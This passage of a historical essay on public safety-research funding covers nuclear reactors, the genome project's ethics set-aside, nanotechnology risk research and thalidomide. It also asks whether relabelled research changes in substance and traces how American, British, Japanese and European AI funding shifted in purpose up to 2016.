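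By 1987 inspection money had nearly tripled and research had lost more than half its purchasing power. Some of the increase in inspection money reflects the number of plants, since over a hundred would soon have operating licences. But the accident also led the NRC to plan for at least two resident inspectors at every site with a working reactor. According to Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC's leaders and Congress told the agency to put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. This evidence suggests that the accident led to lasting regulation but only a temporary increase in research funding.

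Part of the decline came from the end of pipe-break experiments at the LOFT reactor in Idaho, which presumably would have stopped at some point anyway. Idaho's share of NRC research contracts fell from 39% in 1981 to less than 18% in 1986. By the National Academies' totals, that is a drop of about $60 million, or three-fifths of the whole reduction.

Three Mile Island changed what safety researchers studied for much longer than it raised their budget. Spending on risk assessment doubled between 1981 and 1986 while the total budget halved, and work on severe accidents grew too.

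Safety's share of civil reactor research funding probably rose even as the amount spent on safety fell. In 1986 the NRC's $108 million was about 37% of what it and the Department of Energy together planned to spend on such research. In the late 1970s the department's breeder programme had cost far more than all the NRC's research, but by 1986 it had shrunk to about $50 million. The share alone therefore makes support for safety research look stronger than it was.

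### Chernobyl

In February 1986 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, told the Senate that research funding would have fallen by about 53% between 1981 and 1987. After inflation, it would be lower than when the agency was founded. A committee of the National Academies wrote that year that many people thought American nuclear safety research was in trouble, partly because every large American test facility for existing types of reactor was due to close.

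The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. If accidents bring research money, this one should have, because it was far worse than Three Mile Island, the advisers had complaints ready, and the budget was already low.

Chernobyl seems to have made almost no difference to American safety research. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* says the staff concluded that the rules for American reactors needed no immediate changes, and that most of the issues worth pursuing were already under consideration. The NRC limited its follow-up programme to issues with a direct, clear and substantial connection to the accident. Nine months after the explosion, the NRC's executive director was warning that cuts might prevent the agency from finishing an important safety study, according to *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #8* (1987), an activist newsletter from the Environmental Research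 Foundation.

There was a decent technical reason for this. The Soviet reactor used graphite, could become more reactive as its water boiled away, and had no American-style containment building. But the example also fits Birkland's point about groups that contain an issue, because an accident abroad in a reactor of a different design is easy to dismiss as irrelevant at home.

Research funding never became secure at the NRC. In 1998 the safety advisers told the commission that its offices disagreed about whether they needed research, and that money meant for research was being spent on other needs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*, the latest budget request would cut the reactor safety programme by 8.3%, partly by reducing reactor research.

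### The genome project's 5%

The Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence all human DNA, had no accident. But it had awkward historical roots in eugenics, and people could easily imagine an employer or insurer rejecting someone because of a genetic test.

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, took charge of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) part of the Human Genome Project in October 1988. He immediately announced that some of its money should go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. This programme became known as ELSI. Watson began with about 3% of the budget and soon raised this to 5%. The Department of Energy, which ran the other part of the project, reserved 3%. In 1993 Congress made the 5% a legal requirement for the NIH, except in years when it received too few good proposals.

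Five per cent of the NIH's genome budget was a little over $4 million in 1991 and about $18 million in 2003. Because the ethics money was set as a percentage of the budget, it could grow without a new campaign each year. The NRC's researchers never had that protection. The percentage had no particular connection, though, to how much there was to study.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called ELSI a full-employment act for bioethicists. The lawyer Lori Andrews, who later chaired its outside advisers, recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would talk and talk and get nothing done. If he meant it, the set-aside was a way to keep critics busy. In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no good way to turn its studies into policy. Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers in 2008, but it is hard to say how much of it came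 from ELSI research and how much from thirteen years of lobbying.

ELSI is the best example of a set-aside, though not quite an example of safety research. Most of its grants funded work on issues such as privacy, consent and fairness, rather than on physical dangers from the technology.

### Nanotechnology without a fixed share

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre or less, is closer to the nuclear case because the worry was about physical harm. Tiny particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't, and some carbon nanotubes are thin, stiff and durable, like asbestos fibres.

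President Clinton launched the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. At a House hearing in 2003, the chemist Vicki Colvin recommended early research on risks and cited the genome project as a precedent. She warned that public opinion of a technology could go from "wow" to "yuck". At the same hearing, the political theorist Langdon Winner advised Congress not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". The law that followed in December 2003 called for attention to environmental and social concerns but did not set a percentage of funding for them.

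Agencies began counting research on environment, health and safety separately. These are approximate figures by fiscal year.

| Year | Environment, health and safety ($ million) | Whole initiative ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35 | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 38 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48 | 1,425 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 68 | 1,554 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 75 | 1,701 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | about 90 | 1,913 | about 5% |

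Spending on risk research more than doubled in five years, and the rest of the initiative grew too, so the increase didn't come from cuts elsewhere in it. Environmental groups and some of the companies had asked for the increase. In 2005 the heads of Environmental Defense and the chemical company DuPont jointly called for more spending on risk research. European consumers had recently rejected genetically modified food, and makers of nanomaterials wanted to avoid the same reaction to their products.

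Critics thought the sums were too small and included work that wasn't mainly about risk. Andrew Maynard, a physicist at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, wanted at least 10% of the initiative to go to research on risk. His project reviewed the work counted in the 2006 figure and judged that only about $13 million of it, or 1% of the initiative, was highly relevant to risk. The congressional auditors at GAO disputed less of the spending. They found that 22 of the 119 projects listed for 2006, with about a fifth of the money, were not mainly about risk. Many of these were probably useful projects on something else, such as using nanomaterials to detect pollution. The difference between 3% and 1% therefore depends largely on which projects are counted as risk research. The National Research Council concluded in 2008 that the government's research plan lacked a clear strategy,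 so even the relevant projects might not have answered the most important questions.

Nanotechnology had one near-accident, in March 2006, when around a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators later found that it contained no nanoparticles. American spending on risk research rose over the next two years, but the pressure for more had begun earlier, and nobody has shown that the spray contributed to the increase.

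A stronger warning came in 2008, when British researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused the same early damage as asbestos. They identified the hazard before an accident occurred, which is supposed to be the reason for funding safety research.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the case that best fits Kingdon, if the question is about law. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. But the American company had sent tablets to more than a thousand doctors for trials, and at least 17 affected children were born there.

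Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. By June 1962 his bill had lost most of its force. On 15 July the *Washington Post* published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and 87 days later, on 10 October, President Kennedy signed a stronger bill.

The law required companies to show through properly controlled studies that a new drug worked, and generally to obtain the consent of people in trials. Thalidomide, however, did work as a sedative. The problem was that it was dangerous, and the FDA already had the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market. Congress passed the proposal that was ready, without Kefauver's measures on prices, which had been its main purpose.

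The 1962 law made drug companies pay for the evidence and did not create a public research programme on drug safety. The companies have since spent enormous sums on clinical trials, none of which appear in the public research budget. The claim that accidents produce regulation and little research is therefore right about government funding here, but it understates the total amount of research. A rule that forbids firms to sell a product until they have tested it may lead to more safety research than any set-aside.

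### The cases together

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Amount | Share | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety before 1979 | Worrying tests and long hearings | About 2 years from the hearings to the new research office | $52 million in 1975, $157 million in 1979 | 48% of the NRC's budget in 1979 | Grew until 1981 |
| Three Mile Island | Accident | Under 4 months to a request | About $30 million extra requested | 49% of the NRC request for 1981, 28% for 1987 | Total fell after 1981; new topics lasted |
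| Chernobyl, in the United States | Accident abroad | None visible | No visible increase | 28% of the NRC request made before the accident | None |
| Human genome | Promise by the project's director | About a year | About $4 million in 1991, $18 million in 2003 (NIH) | 3%, then 5% | Outlived the project |
| Nanotechnology | Warnings from scientists, campaigners and firms | About 5 years from launch to a separate count | $35 million in 2005, about $90 million in 2010 | 3% to 5%, or 1% on a strict count | At least several years |
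| Thalidomide | Birth defects | 87 days from the news story to the law | No public research programme | None | The law is still in force |

The genome project clearly supports the view that governments fund safety research to win consent for a programme. Nanotechnology supports it too, although Congress set no fixed share for safety and supporters had to argue for the money repeatedly. Reactor research before 1979 is a similar case, because the government wanted permission to keep building reactors, but its opponents had to force it to provide the money.

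The thalidomide case supports Kingdon's account of how the law passed and the regulation view's account of what it contained. For Three Mile Island, Kingdon and Birkland explain why research turned to transients and small leaks, while the regulation view better explains the budget by 1987. Chernobyl favours none of the three. It counts most heavily against the idea that a bad enough accident will bring research money by itself, because American officials could plausibly say that such an accident couldn't happen in the United States.

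## Whether the work changes when its stated purpose changes

Some of the money that American agencies counted as nanotechnology risk research went to projects that were mainly about something else. Sceptics suspect that this is normal, and that many reorientations are mostly relabelling, in which scientists describe their existing work in terms of the government's new aim and continue it unchanged. If they are right, the share of a research budget assigned to each aim depends more on how projects are described than on what research is done.

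Two disputes come close to testing this claim, one about American physics in the Cold War and one about American microbiology after the anthrax letters of 2001. In both, critics complained that the funding had changed the work, which is the opposite of what the sceptics expect.

### What scientists mean by "basic research"

In at least one major case, American scientists changed the label themselves, replacing "pure science" with "basic research". According to Schauz and Kaldewey in *Why Do Concepts Matter in Science Policy?*, the new term helped make plausible the difficult promise that science would bring benefits in the long run if governments left it alone.

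The sociologist Jane Calvert interviewed scientists and policymakers about the term "basic research" and concluded in 2006 that it is flexible and ambiguous, and that scientists use it to gain prestige and resources. The historian Norton Wise describes a researcher with an industrial job title who was looking for a way to identify carcinogens by how their molecules act. The man insisted that his research was pure, although its goal sounds practical. Wise thought the ranking of pure above applied science captured "little more than the class structure of science". Scientists may therefore choose a label for status as well as for money.

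Schauz and Kaldewey, who study the history of such words, think "funding rhetoric" is too simple an explanation. Scholars have attacked the distinction between basic and applied research for decades, yet scientists and universities still use it, partly because it lets groups with conflicting interests talk to each other. The two historians write that most newer terms, such as "strategic research" and "responsible research and innovation", are only decoration among working scientists and policymakers.

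This evidence shows that the labels are loose enough to allow relabelling, but not that the experiments stayed the same. A chemist who starts calling her work "strategic" may have changed it a lot or not at all. Her own account isn't impartial either, since few scientists like to admit that a funder chose their topic.

### Forman and Kevles on Cold War physics

The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military money had changed what American physicists studied, turning physics toward devices and techniques. His main case was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. He argued that the armed forces were using the physicists, even though the physicists thought they were just getting military money for research they wanted to do anyway.

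Part of Forman's evidence was that the military provided 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954 (figures reproduced in Kaiser's 2020 MIT course, *Physics in the 20th Century*). These figures presumably count the Atomic Energy Commission as military. The military's share was much lower across academic research as a whole, so physicists had much less choice of funder than most of their colleagues in other fields.

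Charles Townes and his students at Columbia University built the first maser, which amplifies microwaves using energy stored in molecules, in 1954. The army, navy and air force all supported his laboratory. They wanted shorter radio waves for radar and communications, and Townes was chairing a navy committee on the subject when he had the idea for the maser in 1951. Nobody needed to order him to work on it, because a laboratory with microwave equipment and contracts will train students in microwaves, and they will later propose microwave experiments of their own.

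Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 that physics has no true course that anyone could have diverted it from. He wrote in the working paper *Cold war and hot physics* that defence agencies were the main patrons of America's civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But physics flourished under them and became more diverse. Particle physics, which had little obvious use in weapons, grew alongside microelectronics. Physicists also advised the White House from 1951 and helped to speed up the missile programme, so they partly set the military's aims as well as serving them.

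Kevles's reply is a strong answer to the claim that military funding "distorted" physics, which implies that physics had a proper direction. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the funding changed physics, because even without a proper direction, physics could have developed differently if civilian agencies had paid for it. Testing this would require a comparable country where the military paid for little physics. The Soviet Union, where Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov independently developed the maser, can't serve as that comparison because its physics was heavily militarised too.

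For *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, Bromberg (2006) used the papers of individual physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields Forman's side relied on most. She found that the people who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. The devices still took up hours that could have gone to fundamental work. White (1950) reported in *Research and National Security* that the scientists most in demand for applied projects were often those best prepared for basic research. The physicists Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours over the previous fifteen years had been related to national security.

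According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, the historian Benjamin Wilson argued in 2015 that the field of nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders combined secret research for government contractors with open research at universities. Wilson has since written a book on science advisers, and Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, describes its subjects as experts who promoted arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private. Such people could describe the purpose of their work differently to different audiences, even when the work itself was new.

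Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, conclude from later studies that patronage did not determine the results of research. One of their examples is a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence that funders could not dictate findings, but Forman's argument was about who chose the questions, and the military evidently chose them here.

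The dispute has continued after the Cold War. In an essay for the online magazine Berfrois, the historian Audra Wolfe grants that Forman's side has a point, since most military funding came with conditions even when the funders took a hands-off approach.

Forman seems to be right that military funding changed which topics grew. Masers and nonlinear optics were new topics, not old projects with new names. Particle physics looks more like existing research given a military label, at least in the navy, which decided to drop it after the Mansfield Amendment. Its military purpose had probably never been very strong.

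### The microbiologists' letter

The dispute over biodefence is easier to check because both sides counted grants. In March 2005, 758 scientists told the director of the NIH that biodefence was drawing funds, institutions and researchers away from other work on microbes (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. All the signatories had either served on the NIH's review panels for these fields or received grants through them, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005), so they knew the subject well and had something to lose. The journalist John Dudley Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists joined the criticism.

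The table gives the letter's counts. The second period was eight months shorter than the first, so the last column compares grants per year.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons | 33 | 497 | 15-fold | 17-fold |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes, studied to learn how cells work | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

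The NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), which received the biodefence money, rejected these figures two weeks later. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) objected to the unequal periods, though as the table shows, these explain less than half of either decline. It also objected that the signers had counted grants from only four review panels, while as many as 30 were handling bacterial physiology by 2004. NIAID added that the signers had searched a database of abstracts, in which more grants mention "plague" than study the plague bacterium.

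According to NIAID's own figures, which cover all its research, its budget outside biodefence grew 52%, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. The number of ordinary research grants rose much less, from 3,168 to an estimated 3,280, and had been falling since 2003. NIAID attributed the fall to each grant costing more while its budget had levelled off.

In May the NIH published more detailed figures for the panels in the letter. It had begun sending many applications to temporary "special" panels, which the signers' count left out.

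| Panels | Awards in 2000 | Awards in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Microbial physiology and genetics: standing panels | 90 | 41 |
| The same, with special panels | 119 | 86 |
| Bacteriology and mycology: standing panels | 132 | 78 |
| The same, with special panels | 157 | 156 |

In bacteriology and mycology, the decline disappears once the special panels are included. In microbial physiology a fall of 28% remains, but NIAID accounts for only five of the 33 lost awards, while the NIH's institute for general medical sciences accounts for 18. NIH (2005) blamed the end of the rapid growth in its whole budget, which seems a more likely cause than diversion by NIAID. But the special panels may also have handled many biodefence applications, in which case the combined totals could hide a fall in other research.

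Miller (2005) compared the two sides' numbers in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* and called the result "certainly not a clear picture". NIAID has the better case about the money, since funding for its other research rose and the biodefence money was new. The signers have a better case about the work, because between 2003 and 2005 the number of NIAID's biodefence grants rose by about 400 while the number of its other grants fell by about 200, so a larger share of microbiologists were working under the new aim.

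Some of the new biodefence research was existing research that had been reclassified. NIAID said that general microbiology funds had paid for many studies of anthrax and plague before 2003, and that biodefence funds paid for them afterwards, which freed general funds for other grants. The amounts were probably small, since NIAID traced only $27 million of biodefence grants in 2001, compared with an estimated $484 million in 2005.

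The breadth of the biodefence category matters more. Biodefence money could pay for research on more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's spending on *Salmonella* research grew by 270%, and its spending on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, grew by 560%. The institute credited much of this growth to biodefence and cited the increase as evidence that public health had benefited. That is a fair reply to the letter, but it also means some "biodefence" was the kind of research a health agency might have funded anyway.

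### How to tell relabelling from real change

A new name for a grant programme or, more recently, an AI institute is poor evidence of new work. It would be better to follow the same teams before and after the change. Suppose a laboratory used general funds to study how *Salmonella* invades cells in 2000, and received biodefence funds in 2004. The work changed if half the team had moved to anthrax, but not if the same people were doing the same experiments. The totals that NIAID and its critics exchanged can't distinguish these cases. Bromberg's method of reading scientists' papers can, though it is slow and covers few people.

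Grant applications are quicker to read but less reliable, because applicants write them to please the funder, much as Pentagon managers probably reworded their project descriptions after the Mansfield Amendment. An application's methods and budget are probably more informative than its opening paragraph. If the stated aim is now to protect soldiers but the equipment and bacteria are the same as last time, the work has probably just been relabelled.

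Staff moves are stronger evidence that the work has changed, since learning to work with a new organism takes time and few people would do it just to relabel their research. NIAID did not deny that researchers were moving into biodefence, but saw this as normal. It pointed out that influenza researchers had recently turned to SARS without harming influenza research.

Secrecy and security rules also affect whether the work changes. A physicist who is barred from publishing her results, or from discussing them with foreign students, has a different job even if she uses the same apparatus. If a new funder lets her publish and hire as before, it is more likely that only the stated purpose has changed.

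Publication counts offer a rough check on the biodefence case. *Pathogen Security*, a review article, summarises a study by Dias and colleagues of research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens. The number of papers per year increased markedly, which relabelling alone would not produce, but the number per million dollars fell.

| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
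|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (outside the rules) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the security rules can't explain the whole fall. Some of the rest may come from a shift toward developing vaccines and drugs, which costs more per paper than basic biology, but the study did not examine what kind of research the money funded. Such a shift would be a real change in the work that a count of grants by organism would not show.

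## How public AI funding changed purpose before 2023

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a useful case because the same research teams worked through several changes of aim. A few American laboratories did most of the early work on making computers reason, see and understand speech, and one military agency provided most of their funding. Between 1962 and 2020, governments funded AI to improve military command, to equip particular weapons, to keep up with Japan and, eventually, to make AI trustworthy. Military threat, commercial rivalry and budget control each explain some of these changes. Another recurring cause was that AI often failed to do what its supporters had promised.

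### ARPA's open-ended money

Private money funded the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. According to the National Research Council, the air force and navy then funded most of the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose first program proved theorems in logic. Under a verbal agreement, a military-funded laboratory at MIT gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they supervised some of its graduate students in return.

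Funding grew in 1962, when ARPA opened a computing office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. He justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems, which keep commanders informed and carry their orders, but the researchers mostly chose their own problems. Project MAC, ARPA's large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up AI groups at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where engineers made Shakey, a robot that planned its own route around a set of rooms.

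The threat view explains why the government created ARPA after Sputnik, but it explains much less about why the agency paid for theorem-proving. Licklider had a military reason for the programme as a whole, but he asked for very little military work in return for funding.

### The turn to military uses

Lawrence Roberts, who took over the office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line and divided it into subprogrammes. Officials and Congress could now see what they were paying for, and researchers had to write interim reports and show tangible results. The Mansfield Amendment, passed that November, also made military relevance a legal requirement. ARPA's payments to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, but researchers there began to feel constrained.

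In 1971 Roberts started a programme on speech understanding, with $3 million a year for five years. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it, and the committee's chairman thought the task impossible. Roberts wanted a machine that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room.

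After five years Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had agreed at the start exactly how to test the systems, so some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency, by then called DARPA, dropped the five-year follow-up that Roberts had planned. Licklider said later that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a striking device.

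Some of the work continued in industry. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon under the programme, took their statistical methods to IBM and later founded a company that sold dictation software. DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, this time agreeing on the tests with the researchers beforehand.

Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* compares George Heilmeier's push for applications at DARPA in the 1970s with that of Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. Tether based many funding decisions on whether one of the armed services had budgeted to continue the project. He did this three decades after Congress had relaxed the Mansfield rule, so a director could evidently push the agency toward weapons without a law requiring it.

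### Lighthill's report

British AI researchers depended mainly on the Science Research Council, a civil body that funded university science. By 1971 it was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent assessment, which took him 39 days.

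The council published Lighthill's survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of automation aimed at practical tasks, and of computer models that helped to explain the brain. He thought the third part, which he called "building robots", was failing. It was supposed to connect the other two, and it included language and general problem-solving as well as actual robots.

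Lighthill's main technical argument concerned what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution has to consider possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each added step. With 10 choices at each step, going from six steps to twelve raises the number from a million to a trillion. Programs coped only when people supplied a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, so Lighthill doubted that successes with toy blocks on a table would carry over to the wider world.

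Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the disputed part had its own scientific aim of finding general principles of intelligent behaviour. He also doubted that the two parts Lighthill liked could flourish without it. McCarthy objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that most AI researchers would not recognise their field in Lighthill's three categories.

Lighthill's report did not recommend specific funding levels, but the council and much of the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Edinburgh's robot Freddy, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, soon lost its funding. The university reorganised its AI groups, and Donald Michie, who had led the robot work, was sidelined. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that these changes had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but as the report's author he was not a neutral judge.

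Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had steered Lighthill's apparently independent report at the outset. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The budget-control view therefore fits the decision to commission the report, and the doctrine view fits part of what Lighthill wrote. Military threat played no part. Several British researchers had told Lighthill that they wanted to keep their field civilian, so they had no defence ministry to turn to when the council lost interest.

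### Did the amendment or the report cause the decline?

Histories of AI often blame the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report for an "AI winter" in the 1970s. The National Research Council gives both a large role, saying that the amendment forced Roberts and his successors to justify AI by its immediate use to the military, and that Lighthill's criticism led the Pentagon to set up its own panel. The sociologist James Fleck argued that the Lighthill and Pentagon reviews then led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. However, Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

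ARPA's turn toward military needs began before the Mansfield Amendment, which weakens the case that the amendment caused it. The agency then judged that all its projects met the amendment's test of military relevance, and in 1971 it started a $15 million speech programme.

Disappointing results had also reduced funding before either event. The US government cut funding for machine translation after a critical review in 1966. IBM had become less interested in AI by about 1960, when an internal report advised against broad support for it, and AT&T cut back too. The National Research Council explains that these firms saw no marketable results for a decade or more. The amendment did not apply to companies spending their own money, and Lighthill had not yet written on the subject, so the companies' retreat is good evidence that AI's slow progress could deter a funder by itself.

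It is also doubtful that the field as a whole declined. In Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. He cites figures, apparently for membership, that rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. TWiT's *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of an interview with Haigh, says that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, whose leaders wrote many of the field's memoirs, lost easy government money while the field around them expanded.

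Membership can grow without funding growing, so Haigh's figures don't show how funding changed. Most likely, AI kept growing while its funders became stricter because results had disappointed them. The amendment and the Lighthill report gave officials respectable reasons to act. This mattered more in Britain because one council paid for most of the work there.

### One Japanese plan and three answers

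In 1982 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its planners said these machines would raise productivity in offices and services, save energy and help an ageing society. They also wanted to show that Japan could do original research. Eight companies lent engineers to a new institute in Tokyo.

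The plan alarmed other governments, although it had produced nothing yet. They all responded by funding similar technologies, but for quite different purposes.

| Programme | Public money | Who paid | Main reason given | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | About ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) | MITI | New industries and social needs | A central institute and its member companies |
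| Strategic Computing (US), 1983–93 | About $1 billion | DARPA | Better weapons and command systems | Mostly companies, with universities |
| Alvey (Britain), 1983–88 | About £200 million | Trade department £110 million, science council £50 million, Ministry of Defence £40 million | Competitiveness | Companies and universities in joint projects |
| ESPRIT (Europe), first phase, 1984–88 | About 750 million ECU | European Community | Competitiveness | Companies and universities from several countries |

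(The ECU was the accounting unit that preceded the euro. The Alvey and ESPRIT figures leave out industry's own contributions, and all the programmes except the Japanese one spent heavily on things other than AI, such as chips and software.)

The Alvey committee, named after its chairman, John Alvey of British Telecom, recommended a national programme after British delegates had heard Japan's plans in Tokyo. It wanted the state to pay up to 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but Margaret Thatcher's government agreed to 50%. The programme, in which Edinburgh took part, revived public support for AI under the commercial-sounding name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Robotics had not suddenly improved in the meantime, so Japan's plans explain the renewed support much better than scientific progress does.

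ESPRIT's founders wanted European electronics firms to catch up with American and Japanese ones, and hoped that joint research would make the European firms less attached to their national markets. The European Community had no role in defence research, so it could not justify the programme on military grounds.

### How Strategic Computing was sold and spent

DARPA's plan of October 1983 promised "new-generation" computing, a phrase close to the Japanese one, but its title also promised to apply this to critical problems in defence. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, explain how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the idea. He tied it to Reagan's military build-up and then tied both to Congress's worries about Japan. (DARPA had commissioned their history, then withdrew its support partway through. Its officials feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and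 that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency.)

Cooper stressed to the House Armed Services Committee that existing military computers could not adapt to an enemy's unexpected actions. The plan offered the army a driverless vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help manage battles. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA pictured the programme as a pyramid, with microelectronics at the bottom and AI at the top, so that progress in the lower layers would support the layers above.

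Many veterans of the programme thought it began because chips and computer designs had at last become good enough for machine intelligence, rather than because of competition with the Soviet Union or Japan. Roland and Shiman take this explanation seriously but also point to the politics of the time. Better technology may explain why researchers proposed the programme in 1983, but Congress also needed a reason to pay for it.

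The National Research Council reproduces figures for federal AI funding from 1984 to 1988, in millions of dollars. The last two columns below combine those figures.

| Fiscal year | Basic AI research | Applied AI research | Total | Part from Strategic Computing | Department of Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 49.0 | 84% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252.0 | 116.0 | 86% |
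| 1988 | 86.0 | 188.0 | 274.0 | 115.0 | 84% |

Fear of Japanese advances in computing helped raise federal AI funding to more than two and a half times its earlier level, but the military's share stayed the same. Civil agencies' AI budgets also grew, from $17 million to $45 million, so the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program does not seem to have taken money from them. The Pentagon similarly funded SEMATECH as a response to Japan.

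The kind of work changed more than the funder did. The applied share rose from 58% to 69%, and about 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. Universities still received more money, because DARPA's funding for basic AI research grew from $21.6 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon also had a vehicle to demonstrate.

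The four programmes suggest that a commercial rival can raise spending on a technology without determining its official aim. Each government gave the money to an existing body, which set the aim, and the American body happened to belong to the Pentagon.

### The cuts of the late 1980s

Companies had rushed to buy "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and special computers to run them on. The programs broke down easily when facts or practices changed. Ordinary workstations became powerful enough to replace the special computers, and the market for those computers collapsed in 1987. Strategic Computing's contractors were also missing their milestones.

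Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987 and turned it away from AI. The encyclopaedia article *AI winter* dates the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. Total federal AI funding had not yet fallen, but DARPA's funding for basic AI research dropped from $44 million to $36 million in a year. By the early 1990s, DARPA's new goal was high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction.

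This happened too early to be a result of the Soviet collapse, and defence research in general was still near its peak. Disappointing results and a new manager who did not share his predecessors' faith explain it better. A later column in Communications of the ACM describes the 1980s as a government-funded bubble, followed by the real AI winter, a two-decade slump.

Other governments followed different timetables from the United States. Britain's Alvey programme ended on schedule in 1988. Ministers had decided that firms should pay for near-market research, and they replaced Alvey with a smaller programme. The European Community roughly doubled its contribution to ESPRIT for the second phase. Japan finished its project in 1992 with working parallel computers that few people wanted to buy, and MITI released the software for free.

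Some American AI research continued under other names, so the slump was partly a decline in the use of the term "AI". By 1995 DARPA had spread its AI research across programmes for particular applications, one of which, on intelligent systems and software, received about $60 million a year. DARPA's budget for more basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The number of American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules for patenting algorithms account for some of the increase.

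### Safety becomes a named aim

By 2016 companies were spending heavily on machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in data, and such programs were beating people at tasks that had long seemed out of reach. That October the Obama administration published the first national strategic plan for AI research. By its own count, the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

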